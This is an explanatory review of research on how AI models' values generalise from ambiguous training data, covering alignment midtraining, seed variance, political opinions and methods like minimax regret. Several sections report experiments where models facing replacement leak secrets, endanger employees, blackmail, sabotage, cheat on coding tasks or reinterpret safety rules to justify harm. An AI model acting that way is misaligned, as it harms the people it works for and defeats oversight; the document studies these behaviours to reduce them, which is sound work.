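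A developer could not have discovered the change by talking to the model. Baines and colleagues asked the 90% model and the 13% model what the charter required, how they would choose a crew, and whether they would put a fairness rule above profit. The two models gave nearly the same answers. Testing which value a model has learned therefore requires observing its choices in cases where the values conflict.

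Baines and colleagues trained four control versions of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on different amounts of unrelated text. After training on the same ambiguous examples, the versions followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time, in order from least to most unrelated text. Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions, so sampling error is about one percentage point, and there is no steady trend. The rates differed by as much as 17 points for some reason unrelated to either motive. The cause may have been chance in training or the extra text itself, but one run of each version is not enough to tell which.

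### Agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on behaviour with higher stakes than in the cheese experiment. The model works as a company's email agent and reads messages indicating that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee, and earlier research had found that many models do so.

A spec about self-preservation and protecting one's own goals explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also borrows from Buddhist thought about impermanence. The models trained first on documents about this spec, then on short conversations that followed it. The comparison method used the same kind of conversations, with written reasoning before each answer, but no documents.

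| Rate of harmful actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

These are averages over four seeds. Most of the improvement in Qwen2.5 depended on the documents, but in Qwen3 the conversations alone produced most of it, and adding the documents halved the remaining rate. Li and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With reasoning included, Qwen3 eventually reached a rate near zero whether or not it had been trained on the documents. They take this as a sign that midtraining might add little when developers do a lot of later training, although a harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

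Baines and colleagues obtained similar rates when they re-tested the published models and when they trained their own. They then replaced some of the good conversations with ones that contradicted the spec. With 2% replaced, the rate of harmful actions in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% in a model that had not read the documents. With 20% replaced, Qwen2.5 returned to its original rate of 67%. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the conversations were bad. The documents therefore offered some protection against bad examples, but how much depended on the model.

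This test is more realistic than the one about cheese, but it is weaker evidence about ambiguity. The test scenario was about self-preservation, which the documents discussed at length. The models may have behaved better because they had more training on the subject, not because the documents clarified which of several values the conversations expressed.

### Rules and the reasons for them

If a model's later behaviour depends on which explanation it attaches to its training examples, a spec that gives reasons should work better than a bare list of rules. Li and colleagues compared three specs built around the same five rules, using the same amount of training data for each. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third, as long as the second, split each rule into many more specific ones.

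Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the short one. They differed in their rates of what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. With the bare rules, the rate was 20% in Qwen2.5 and 6% in Qwen3. More detailed rules reduced the rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations reduced them to 2% and 0%. Rules with no stated purpose can be read in several ways, so a model under pressure can use a reading that permits the harmful action.

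Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found something similar with good examples in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people or sabotaging their work in fictional dilemmas by training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant avoided the harmful act in both sets of examples, but only the responses that discussed ethics made its reason clear. Without that discussion, it might have avoided the act for many reasons, including not noticing the opportunity.

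The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. It contained no such temptations, yet it achieved the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. A general concern for ethics could explain the advice in these conversations, but a narrow habit of refusing one kind of temptation could not.

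Explanations have not replaced examples, however. When Baines and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on documents about the charter and then on ambiguous assignments, it followed the charter 65% of the time, compared with 22% for the control. This fell to 37% when they removed all the worked cases from the documents and kept only the descriptions. Rules that appeared in the documents but never in fine-tuning also transferred poorly. After training on examples of five of the charter's seven deciding clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed those five almost perfectly, but it followed the other two 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents.

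### Why OpenAI's midtraining faded

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, describing AI systems that choose well in fictional scenarios. They trained another on the same amount of text about AI systems that choose badly, and skipped this stage for the third. They then fine-tuned all three and applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

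The three versions ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, though the gaps were small. In more realistic conversations, the version trained on documents about bad AI systems usually behaved as well as the one trained on documents about good ones. It did better than that version on a test of concern for human well-being and worse on a test involving blackmail. Both versions did at least as well as the one trained without the documents. When the models worked as agents and could cheat on impossible coding tasks or secretly break rules, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. On most of the conversation tests, further reinforcement learning improved the behaviour of all three versions and had a larger effect than the documents.

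Cameron Tice and colleagues had written the documents for an earlier study. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the effect they found persisted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvements from this kind of training also survived reinforcement learning.

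The results most likely differ because of the training that followed the documents. Li and colleagues followed them with conversations that expressed the same values, and neither stage alone came close to the combined result. OpenAI followed them with tasks that reward correct answers regardless of the model's values. Nothing in that training connected the well-behaved AI in the stories with the assistant. Anthropic's methods, by contrast, include reinforcement learning on requests that test harmlessness.

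This can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues saw an improvement even when they followed the stories with only general conversations. The content of the documents may also matter. OpenAI used scenarios about various fictional AI systems, while Li and colleagues used documents about what Llama or Qwen itself values and why. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude behaved worse in a fictional dilemma when the AI had another name, which suggests that a model does not automatically apply what it has learned about other AI systems to itself, or the reverse. OpenAI's researchers add that both sets of documents may have made AI safety more prominent to the model, which would explain why even the bad examples sometimes helped.

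Reinforcement learning may also weaken the effect directly. Baines and colleagues trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on the ambiguous assignments in two ways. When it learned by imitating correct answers, having read about the charter made a clear difference. When it learned from rewards without writing out its reasoning, the difference was only 8 percentage points, and even the model that had read about the charter usually chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Both motives earned full reward in training, so the reward did not favor abandoning the charter. The training method changed which motive prevailed, even though the tasks were equally ambiguous under both methods.

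No experiment has varied the midtraining documents, the later fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning one at a time. Until one does, midtraining experiments are good evidence that the documents a model is trained on earlier can determine which value it learns from ambiguous examples, but they give little reason to think that the value will last through a modern training process.

### Values and surface features in the prompt

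*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which explanation language models prefer when they have no documents to guide them. Its design is much like the maze in which every door is red. A model sees a series of choices made by one user, in which a value always goes together with a superficial feature. For example, the user always picks the AI system that avoids harm and addresses people formally over the one that promotes justice and addresses them informally. The test then swaps the features, and the model must predict whether the user would prefer an informal system that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

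The benchmark uses eleven values. Six are duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and making amends, and five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values, such as tradition and security. A language model generated twenty pairs of superficial features, and human raters confirmed that the features were shallow and that neither one in a pair was obviously better. The choices are set in areas where companies already sell AI assistants, including law, finance and healthcare.

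Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials, compared with the 50% that guessing would have given. Every model scored below 50%, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Showing the models 40 earlier choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, as expected, because each additional choice was ambiguous in the same way. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the larger model followed the value less often than the smaller one.

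The models learned from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, and they were predicting someone else's choices. The result therefore concerns the explanations that models default to after their ordinary training. It does not show what they would come to value if a developer fine-tuned them on the same examples. Li and colleagues changed the weights and measured the models' own stated preferences, so the two experiments do not conflict.

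The surface feature can also be the right guess, since someone who has chosen the formal assistant forty times may well care about formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the benchmark to compare models rather than treating 30% as a grade. Human participants predicted the expected choice 91% of the time in a related exercise, but the researchers had told them the user's value, which the models had to infer.

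Follow-up tests suggest that the models could recognise a value but seldom inferred it from a pattern of choices. Explicitly telling them to look for the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%. Asking them to reason in writing lowered it to 25%, because they often focused on the superficial features in their reasoning. Yet they were good at matching options to values when the researchers named the values. Results also differed by value, with the models following tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%.

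The models tended to make the same guesses. Any two gave the same answer to 74% of the questions on average. If each had followed the value at random 30% of the time, they would have agreed on only

$$0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58\%.$$

The nine models seem to share a bias towards surface features rather than each resolving the ambiguity differently. However, all nine are older models, the newest from April 2025.

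### Predicting what else a value will change

Ordinary fine-tuning data isn't designed to fit exactly two values. Developers train a model to be more honest or more supportive and then find out what else has changed. Emergent misalignment is the extreme case, but training for good values can also have side effects. For instance, training a model to be warmer can make it more likely to agree with conspiracy theories.

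Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured these side effects across 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or avoiding unnecessary warnings. For each of 49 of these values, they trained two copies of each of four pretrained models (two OLMo and two Qwen). One copy learned to imitate 5,000 good answers. The other was trained on 4,000 pairs of answers using direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They then tested each copy on all 66 values with 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions.

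Let $a$ be a model's score for some value before training and $a'$ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The effect of the training on that value is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

If training on honest feedback raises a model's score for respecting users' choices from 0.6 to 0.8, $G$ is 0.5, because the increase is half the gap between 0.6 and the maximum of 1. If the score instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3, $G$ is −0.5, because the score has halved.

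In one of the Qwen models that Liu and colleagues trained on comparisons, training had an average effect of 0.33 on the intended value. Its average effect on other values, ignoring direction, was 0.18, more than half as large.

A developer could hardly have predicted these effects with the obvious method, which is to compare the written descriptions of two values. This method assumes that training on one value will most affect those that sound similar, but the correlation between the similarity of the descriptions and the measured effects was 0.05.

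A better method used the model's internal activations. Liu and colleagues had the pretrained model write answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave each value a direction inside the model. The more closely two values' directions matched, the more training on one tended to raise the other, with a correlation of 0.45. Comparing only the text of the answers worked less well than this, but better than the earlier method. A value's side effects are therefore easier to predict from how a model behaves when it applies the value than from how people define it.

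A method based on similarity can reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single number, while the effects can differ by direction. For example, training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. Liu and colleagues calculated the limit by averaging the two effects for every pair and correlating the averages with the original figures. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation in the ranking of effects, and 0.89 would account for about 79%, so most of the variation that such a method could predict remains unpredicted.

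Liu and colleagues also used this approach to study combinations of values. They trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a made-up earlier answer from the model that went against its training. Models were more likely to return to their values in the next answer when the internal directions for those values were more alike, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' descriptions again predicted little.

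For the threat model, the most interesting result is how similar the effects were across pretrained models. When Liu and colleagues used the same training method, the pattern of effects in one pretrained model correlated with the pattern in another at 0.87 to 0.94, even across families and sizes. The correlation between the two training methods was only 0.58 to 0.69, even within a single model. The two methods also used different data, so the method itself may not be responsible for the difference. The choice of pretrained model strongly affected whether reward models leaned towards freedom or love, but here it mattered less than how the developer taught the value.

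The patterns in separately trained models could not match this closely if small accidents of training decided how a value generalises. However, some values may rise or fall regardless of what a developer trains, which would increase all the correlations. The scores are also averages over many scenarios, so two models with the same average for honesty could be honest in different situations. All the comparisons are between different pretrained models or different training methods, so they give only a loose bound on how much two runs of identical training would differ.

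## How far language models differ when only chance differs

Researchers can repeat a language model's pretraining with a new seed or repeat only the fine-tuning, and the two can give different results. Studies of training history do not measure chance, because they compare models deliberately trained on different data or in a different order.

### New pretraining seeds

In the BERT experiment on syntax, all 100 copies started from the same pretrained model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, with different starting weights and text order each time, and then fine-tuned every model on MNLI with several seeds. Two models with the same pretraining seed gave the same label to 93.6% of familiar examples, and two with different pretraining seeds did so for 90.1%. On the HANS items where the word-overlap shortcut fails, the figures were 88.3% and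 81.9%. The pretraining seed mattered more on these unfamiliar sentences, where accuracy ranged over nearly 20 points across pretraining runs.

They also measured gender bias, which D'Amour and colleagues had found to vary with the seed. They trained systems to work out whom a pronoun refers to, then tested them on sentences about 60 occupations with male, female or neutral pronouns. A biased system might link "she" to a nurse more readily than it links "he". The researchers measured how much each occupation's results depended on the pronoun and correlated this with US statistics on how many men and women do the job. A correlation of 0 means that the system's errors are unrelated to the job's gender balance, and a correlation near 1 means that they follow it closely.

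Overall accuracy hardly varied between pretraining seeds, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

Some of this spread came from training the pronoun systems rather than from pretraining. Sellam and colleagues trained five systems on each pretrained model. If pretraining made no difference, the averages for each model would vary about as much as the averages of sets of five systems drawn at random from the whole collection. The random sets' averages had a standard deviation of 0.05, while the pretrained models' averages had one of 0.11, so chance in the later training would explain only about a fifth of the variance. When the team trained 25 more systems on each of five pretrained models, four of the models gave fairly similar results, but the fifth averaged 0.57, compared with 0.37 for the model they tested it against.

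Sellam and colleagues reduced the average bias by further pretraining all 25 models on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and most of the models improved, but the treated models still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. Someone who compared only one treated model with one untreated model could, by chance, have concluded that the treatment increased the bias.

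Models that predict the next word, as chat assistants do, appear to vary less from run to run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests was consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had shown sudden spikes in their training loss, so a developer would have had a warning. Agreement on individual answers was more moderate, settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four equally popular options, that means two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time.

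Three tests of gender bias also gave quite different results across the PolyPythias seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to the tests, which they consider too small or too poorly written to be reliable. A score based on only 60 occupations may be unreliable for the same reason. However, the analysis that found a difference between the outlying BERT model and its neighbour accounted for the small number of occupations, so at least part of that difference is probably real.

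Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that models' refusal patterns correlate at 0.984 between fine-tuning seeds of one pretraining run, 0.811 between pretraining runs on the same data and 0.779 across data sets. The reward models built on T5 also disagreed more when their pretraining seeds differed. Anyone who repeats only the fine-tuning may therefore underestimate how much of a model's behaviour is due to chance.

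### New fine-tuning seeds

Most people who adapt a language model start from a pretrained model that someone else released, so chance enters their work only in fine-tuning. Even harmless fine-tuning data can make a model more likely to comply with dangerous requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much this effect depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on each of two public general-instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions, using five seeds for every combination. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and had another language model judge how many they fulfilled.

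Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination. The gap between seeds was widest for the Llama model after four passes through one of the collections, when it fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests, depending on the seed.

Part of that gap comes from randomness in the answers, because the models did not always respond to a request in the same way. Suppose five identical models each had a 78% chance of fulfilling any given request. The standard error of each score would be

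$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{440}} \approx 2.0 \text{ percentage points},$$

and the five scores would typically span about 5 points. The 9-point gap is also the largest of many that Fraser and colleagues could have reported. The seed probably changed the models' harmfulness by a few points, whereas the increase itself was an error that all the runs shared.

The content of the data made a larger difference. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions instead of the human-written ones. Harmfulness rose only slightly by the end of training, and with one of the collections it fell at first.

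Other traits vary more. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists have documented in people. For most of them, the researchers gave a model two versions of the same decision, one with an added element. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of the equipment to allocate to a project, either directly or after asking whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the added element shifts the answer as it would in people, and negative if the shift is in the opposite direction.

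OLMo-7B and T5-11B were each fine-tuned with three random seeds. The table shows some of the results alongside scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model and measure | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, MMLU | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| OLMo, preference for the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, extra weight on bad news | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| OLMo, letting one good trait colour the rest | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
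| T5, MMLU | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| T5, favouring one's own group | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| T5, judging arguments by whether they sound believable | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

This looks like the BERT result again, with runs that score the same on an ordinary test but lean in opposite directions elsewhere. One OLMo run favoured leaving things as they were, and the other two leaned against it. Each bias was tested on 1,000 cases, so the difference between −0.53 and 0.27 is far too large to be sampling noise.

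But the table includes the most extreme cases. Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation between the three OLMo runs averages about 0.10, and many biases barely moved. The steady MMLU scores also exaggerate the contrast, because they average over very many questions. When Itzhak and colleagues compared the biases with individual MMLU subjects, the biases varied only slightly more than the subject scores did.

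The same study tried to separate the effect of the pretrained model from that of the fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on T5's data and T5 on OLMo's, again with three seeds, and measured the distance between the models' bias scores. Models built on the same pretrained model were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models built on different ones. Models fine-tuned on the same data were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for models fine-tuned on different data. They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. The pretrained model did matter more than the data, but sharing one brought two models only about 11% closer together, so most of the distance between them had other causes. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, size and training text, so the study doesn't show what changing only the pretraining seed would do.

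Betley and colleagues found a sharper split between fine-tuning seeds in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They fine-tuned a model to answer as a particular US president when the prompt contained that president's number code, and left some presidents out of the training data. With some seeds but not others, the model learned how codes matched presidents and took on the missing roles when given the right codes. This is a difference in kind, but it is also partly a difference in skill, since a model has to work out the code before it can play the part. The result therefore does not show that two equally able models came to favour different things.

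Emergent misalignment itself seems more predictable. Zhang and colleagues recorded a pretrained model's internal activations on their test questions before fine-tuning it on bad advice, and could use them to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The seed could still raise or lower misalignment on all the questions together.

### Political and social opinions

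*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to values in the ordinary sense. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American public and kept those on which the most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. This left 200 questions for the comparison by party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They then fine-tuned three pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

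Let $n_1$ be the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's most common answer, and $n_2$ the number on which it gives the second group's. The agreement score is

$$\mathrm{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

If a model gives the Democratic answer to 60 questions, the Republican answer to 30 and some other answer to 10, its score is $60/90$, or 0.67. A score of 0.5 means the model gives the Democratic and Republican answers equally often.

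The models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. After supervised fine-tuning on a mixture with 60% Democratic answers, a Llama model scored 0.72, and with 40% it scored 0.26. This held for questions that the training data covered in different words. On new questions, their answers leaned the same way but less strongly.

Liu, Xu and colleagues repeated the party experiment with two more seeds, which changed the order of the data, the starting values of the added weights and any random sampling during training. The exaggeration appeared with all three seeds. The agreement score typically had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.08 across seeds, depending on the model and the training method. By comparison, switching from all-Republican to all-Democratic data raised the Llama model's score from 0.00 to 0.98.

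Direct preference optimisation varied least between seeds in all three models. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning varied more in two of them, possibly because it learns from answers that the model samples at random. Even there, the data mixture had a far greater effect than the seed. Runs with the same score might still answer many questions differently.

### Similar opinions with different histories

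A model's earlier training had a much larger effect than the seed. In one set of runs, Liu, Xu and colleagues first trained the Llama model only on Republican answers and then tried to bring it back to neutral. Supervised fine-tuning achieved this with an even mix of Republican and Democratic answers, while direct preference optimisation needed 70% Democratic answers. With reinforcement learning, the model stayed Republican even when every example rewarded the Democratic answer.

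The training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model produce several answers to a question and strengthens those that earn more reward than the others. A model that always gives the Republican answer never produces a Democratic one to strengthen. Its answers all earn the same reward, so it learns nothing from them. Two models could therefore go through the same final stage of training and end up with opposite opinions.

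Models can also reach similar agreement scores through different training, and Liu, Xu and colleagues tested whether such models held their opinions equally firmly. They trained 297 versions of the Llama model. The first stage of training made each version Republican, neutral or Democratic, and one or two further stages followed. They then tried to push each version towards the side it disagreed with. The flip rate is the share of the answers matching a model's own side that switched to the other side's answer. For example, if a Democratic model gave the Democratic answer to 80 questions and an intervention changed 20 of those to the Republican answer, the flip rate would be 25%.

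The table shows average flip rates for models with two stages of training. "Democratic" means a final agreement score above 0.6, and "Republican" means a score below 0.4.

| After the first stage | After the second stage | Prompt orders the model to pick the other side's answer | Researchers halve the second stage's changes to the weights | Researchers train on 40 examples from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
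| Neutral | Democratic | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% |
| Neutral | Republican | 10% | 11% | 36% |
| Republican | Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic | Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% |

Models that began neutral were the easiest to sway with a prompt. Those that had switched sides hardly responded to prompts, but many of their answers reverted when the researchers weakened the second stage of training. A developer who saw only the questionnaire results would have had no reason to expect these differences.

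The high figures for halving the second stage's changes are partly a matter of arithmetic. In a model that has switched sides, the first stage's changes still push towards the old opinion, so halving the changes that oppose them lets some of that opinion return. This doesn't happen in a model that never switched, because both stages push the same way. The result still confirms that later training had suppressed the earlier opinion without erasing it. The effect of the prompts is harder to explain and more relevant to a model in use.

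The groups are not perfectly matched, because scores of 0.65 and 0.99 both count as Democratic. Some of the models that started neutral may therefore have ended with weaker opinions. The two groups that switched sides contain only eight and nine models, and none of these used reinforcement learning in the second stage, because that method could not reverse an opinion. The check with extra seeds covered the agreement scores but not the flip rates. But the main pattern recurred in the other two pretrained models. With two- and three-stage training combined, halving the last stage flipped 32% to 38% of answers in models whose first opinion had changed, compared with only 2% or 3% in models that had kept it.

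This is the kind of path dependence that Brown and Young found in their maze agents, which kept an early goal through later training that never rewarded it. Chance plays little part in it, but companies don't always know a model's training history, because many build on models that others have trained.

### What the questionnaires measure

A survey answer is weak evidence of a value if it depends on the layout of the question. Liu, Xu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options but kept the numbering the same. In most cases this also reversed the effect of the training data, so models trained on mostly Democratic answers moved towards Republican ones. The models had apparently learned to pick a certain number at least as much as a certain opinion. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect for most training methods.

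Ordinary chat models have a similar weakness. Three of them answered the same questions in five formats, and their answers to the version with reversed options differed from their answers to the other versions about half the time. The agreement between seeds may therefore show that fine-tuning reliably teaches a model which number to choose. The flip rates have the same problem because they count changes in the same kind of answer.

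The other measures also have limits. A cognitive bias is closer to a flaw in reasoning than to a preference. A model does choose whether to refuse a dangerous request, but one that complies may have lost a habit of refusing without gaining any aim. None of these experiments tests whether models from different seeds each choose consistently across a range of practical situations where two values conflict.

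### Few seeds and small models

Most of the fine-tuning studies used three seeds, or five at most. That is enough to detect a large spread in ordinary behaviour, but not to find rare failures. If one run in ten failed, the chance of seeing no failures would be $0.9^3$, or 73%, with three runs, 59% with five, and still 7% with 25. Three runs are also too few to show whether models fall into separate clusters, as the BERT copies did, or spread along a continuum.

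Studies use few training runs mainly because each run takes so much computing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used one seed throughout because more would have required substantially more computing. Its error bars therefore reflect variation in the test data and leave out most of the variation between training runs. Pretraining takes far more computing. Each of the 25 BERT runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards.

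The largest repeated pretraining that van der Wal and colleagues mention produced ten Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, which were not public when they wrote in 2025. None of the studies above repeats the pretraining of a frontier model. OpenAI came closest in its experiments on emergent misalignment, where it fine-tuned GPT-4o with three seeds on each data set, but every run started from the same pretrained network. Larger models might vary less, because longer training could lead every run to the same solution, but they might also vary in ways that small models cannot, such as in how they pursue a long task without supervision. Repeating only the fine-tuning of a frontier model would be much cheaper than repeating the pretraining too, but pretraining, which seems to matter more, would be the same for every run.

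## Whether broader training and testing can remove the ambiguity

Developers cannot control every accident of training, but they can try to make what a model learns depend less on accidents or a bad inductive bias. The obvious way is to train on more kinds of situations. If some of the training mazes had contained blue doors, an agent that headed for red things would have lost reward, and training would have corrected it.

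### Training on the cases that separate two goals

Adding variety at random is inefficient because the informative cases may be rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a game level distinguishing if an agent could pursue a proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly at the intended one. Suppose a mouse scores 1 point for reaching some cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages about 0.99. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it can end with any policy that scores within 0.02 of the best possible, it can end with this one. Their first theorem generalises the example. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, some policy that pursues the proxy goal scores well enough to be accepted. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a policy.

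Their remedy is to change the objective. An agent's regret in a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best possible score there and the score of its policy $\pi$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels $\Lambda$ that is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

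In practice, a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the agent's score is furthest below the best possible. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 wherever the cheese is reachable but not in the corner, so the adversary would fill the training set with such mazes, even if they were rare at first. By the second theorem, a policy within 0.02 of the minimax optimum scores within 0.02 of the best possible on every mix of levels in the game.

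Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. Standard training produced the wrong goal until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the training set in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The share needed also varies across other games. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels had removed much of the problem. In the maze game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method they tried succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels. The most advanced one, which also edits difficult levels to make similar ones, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

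That result relied on a program that solved each maze to find the best possible score. Without the program, the researchers had to use the highest score the agent had reached in a level. This failed in the game with keys and chests, where the agent seldom got a high score by luck in levels with few chests, so its regret there looked small. In that game, standard training did better than the advanced method. If none of the original levels were distinguishing, the adversary could find such levels only if its edits could create them.

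To work for values, the method would need a reliable reward in the cases that separate one value from another. In a maze, a program can compute this reward from the location of the cheese. Honesty is harder to reward reliably, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains. If people judge a system's answers, it may learn to predict their judgement instead of being honest, even if every judgement they make in training is correct. The two goals lead to different answers only where the judges are wrong, and adding those cases to training would reward the system for repeating the judges' mistaken beliefs.

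A version of minimax regret already exists for language models. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each prompt several times and estimated regret as the gap between the highest reward and the lowest or average reward. They then trained on variations of the prompts with the largest gaps. This raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's win rate on a set of hard user requests from 51.6% to 60.1%. They were testing general quality, not goal misgeneralization, and they treated the reward model as correct. Their estimate would also miss some failures that matter for values, because it is zero for any prompt to which a model always gives the same bad answer.

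Varied training still helps in practice. Anthropic reports that training Claude on a diverse set of reinforcement learning environments reduces its misconduct in unfamiliar test scenarios. Adding descriptions of software tools improved the training data even though the model never used the tools. These results are good evidence for broad training, but they don't show in how many unfamiliar situations Claude would still behave badly.

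### Training models to disagree

Another approach accepts that the data is ambiguous and tries to learn several of the rules that fit it, so that a person can pick one. Retraining with new seeds is a poor way to get such a collection, because the runs may all prefer the same rule. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, force the models apart. In their running example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier can go by the animal or by the background. Their method, DivDis, gives one network two output layers, called heads, and trains both to label these photographs correctly. It also uses unlabelled photographs in which the animals and backgrounds may be mixed. In simplified form, the loss is

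$$L = L_{\text{fit}}(f_1) + L_{\text{fit}}(f_2) + \lambda\, I(\hat y_1; \hat y_2),$$

where $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are the heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs. The mutual information $I$ is zero when one head's answer reveals nothing about the other's. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because the second head could look at the background too and give the opposite answer. Once the heads differ, a person labels a few of the photographs on which they disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets those right.

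Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis on a bird classification task in which the training photographs always showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the chosen head was right 82.4% of the time. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and using the extra labels to choose between those networks raised this only to 36.0%, evidently because both had learned to rely on the background. New seeds would not have fixed this shared error, but DivDis did. With four labels, DivDis also beat two other methods that used 128.

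Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, extended the idea to more than two rules. They built images from four tiles, each of which was enough to give the right label. Standard training used only the easiest tile, a handwritten digit, and did no better than guessing when that tile was uninformative. They then trained eight models together and penalised any two for reacting to the same changes in the image. If $\nabla f_1$ and $\nabla f_2$ record how strongly each pixel affects the two models' outputs, the penalty is

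$$\cos^2(\nabla f_1, \nabla f_2),$$

which is zero when the two are at right angles. By itself, this produced models that each depended on a few isolated pixels. After the researchers also required the models to respond only to the kinds of variation found in the images, some model learned each tile. With further fine-tuning and combining of models, the best model for each tile averaged 85.4% accuracy, almost equal to the 85.5% from training on that tile directly.

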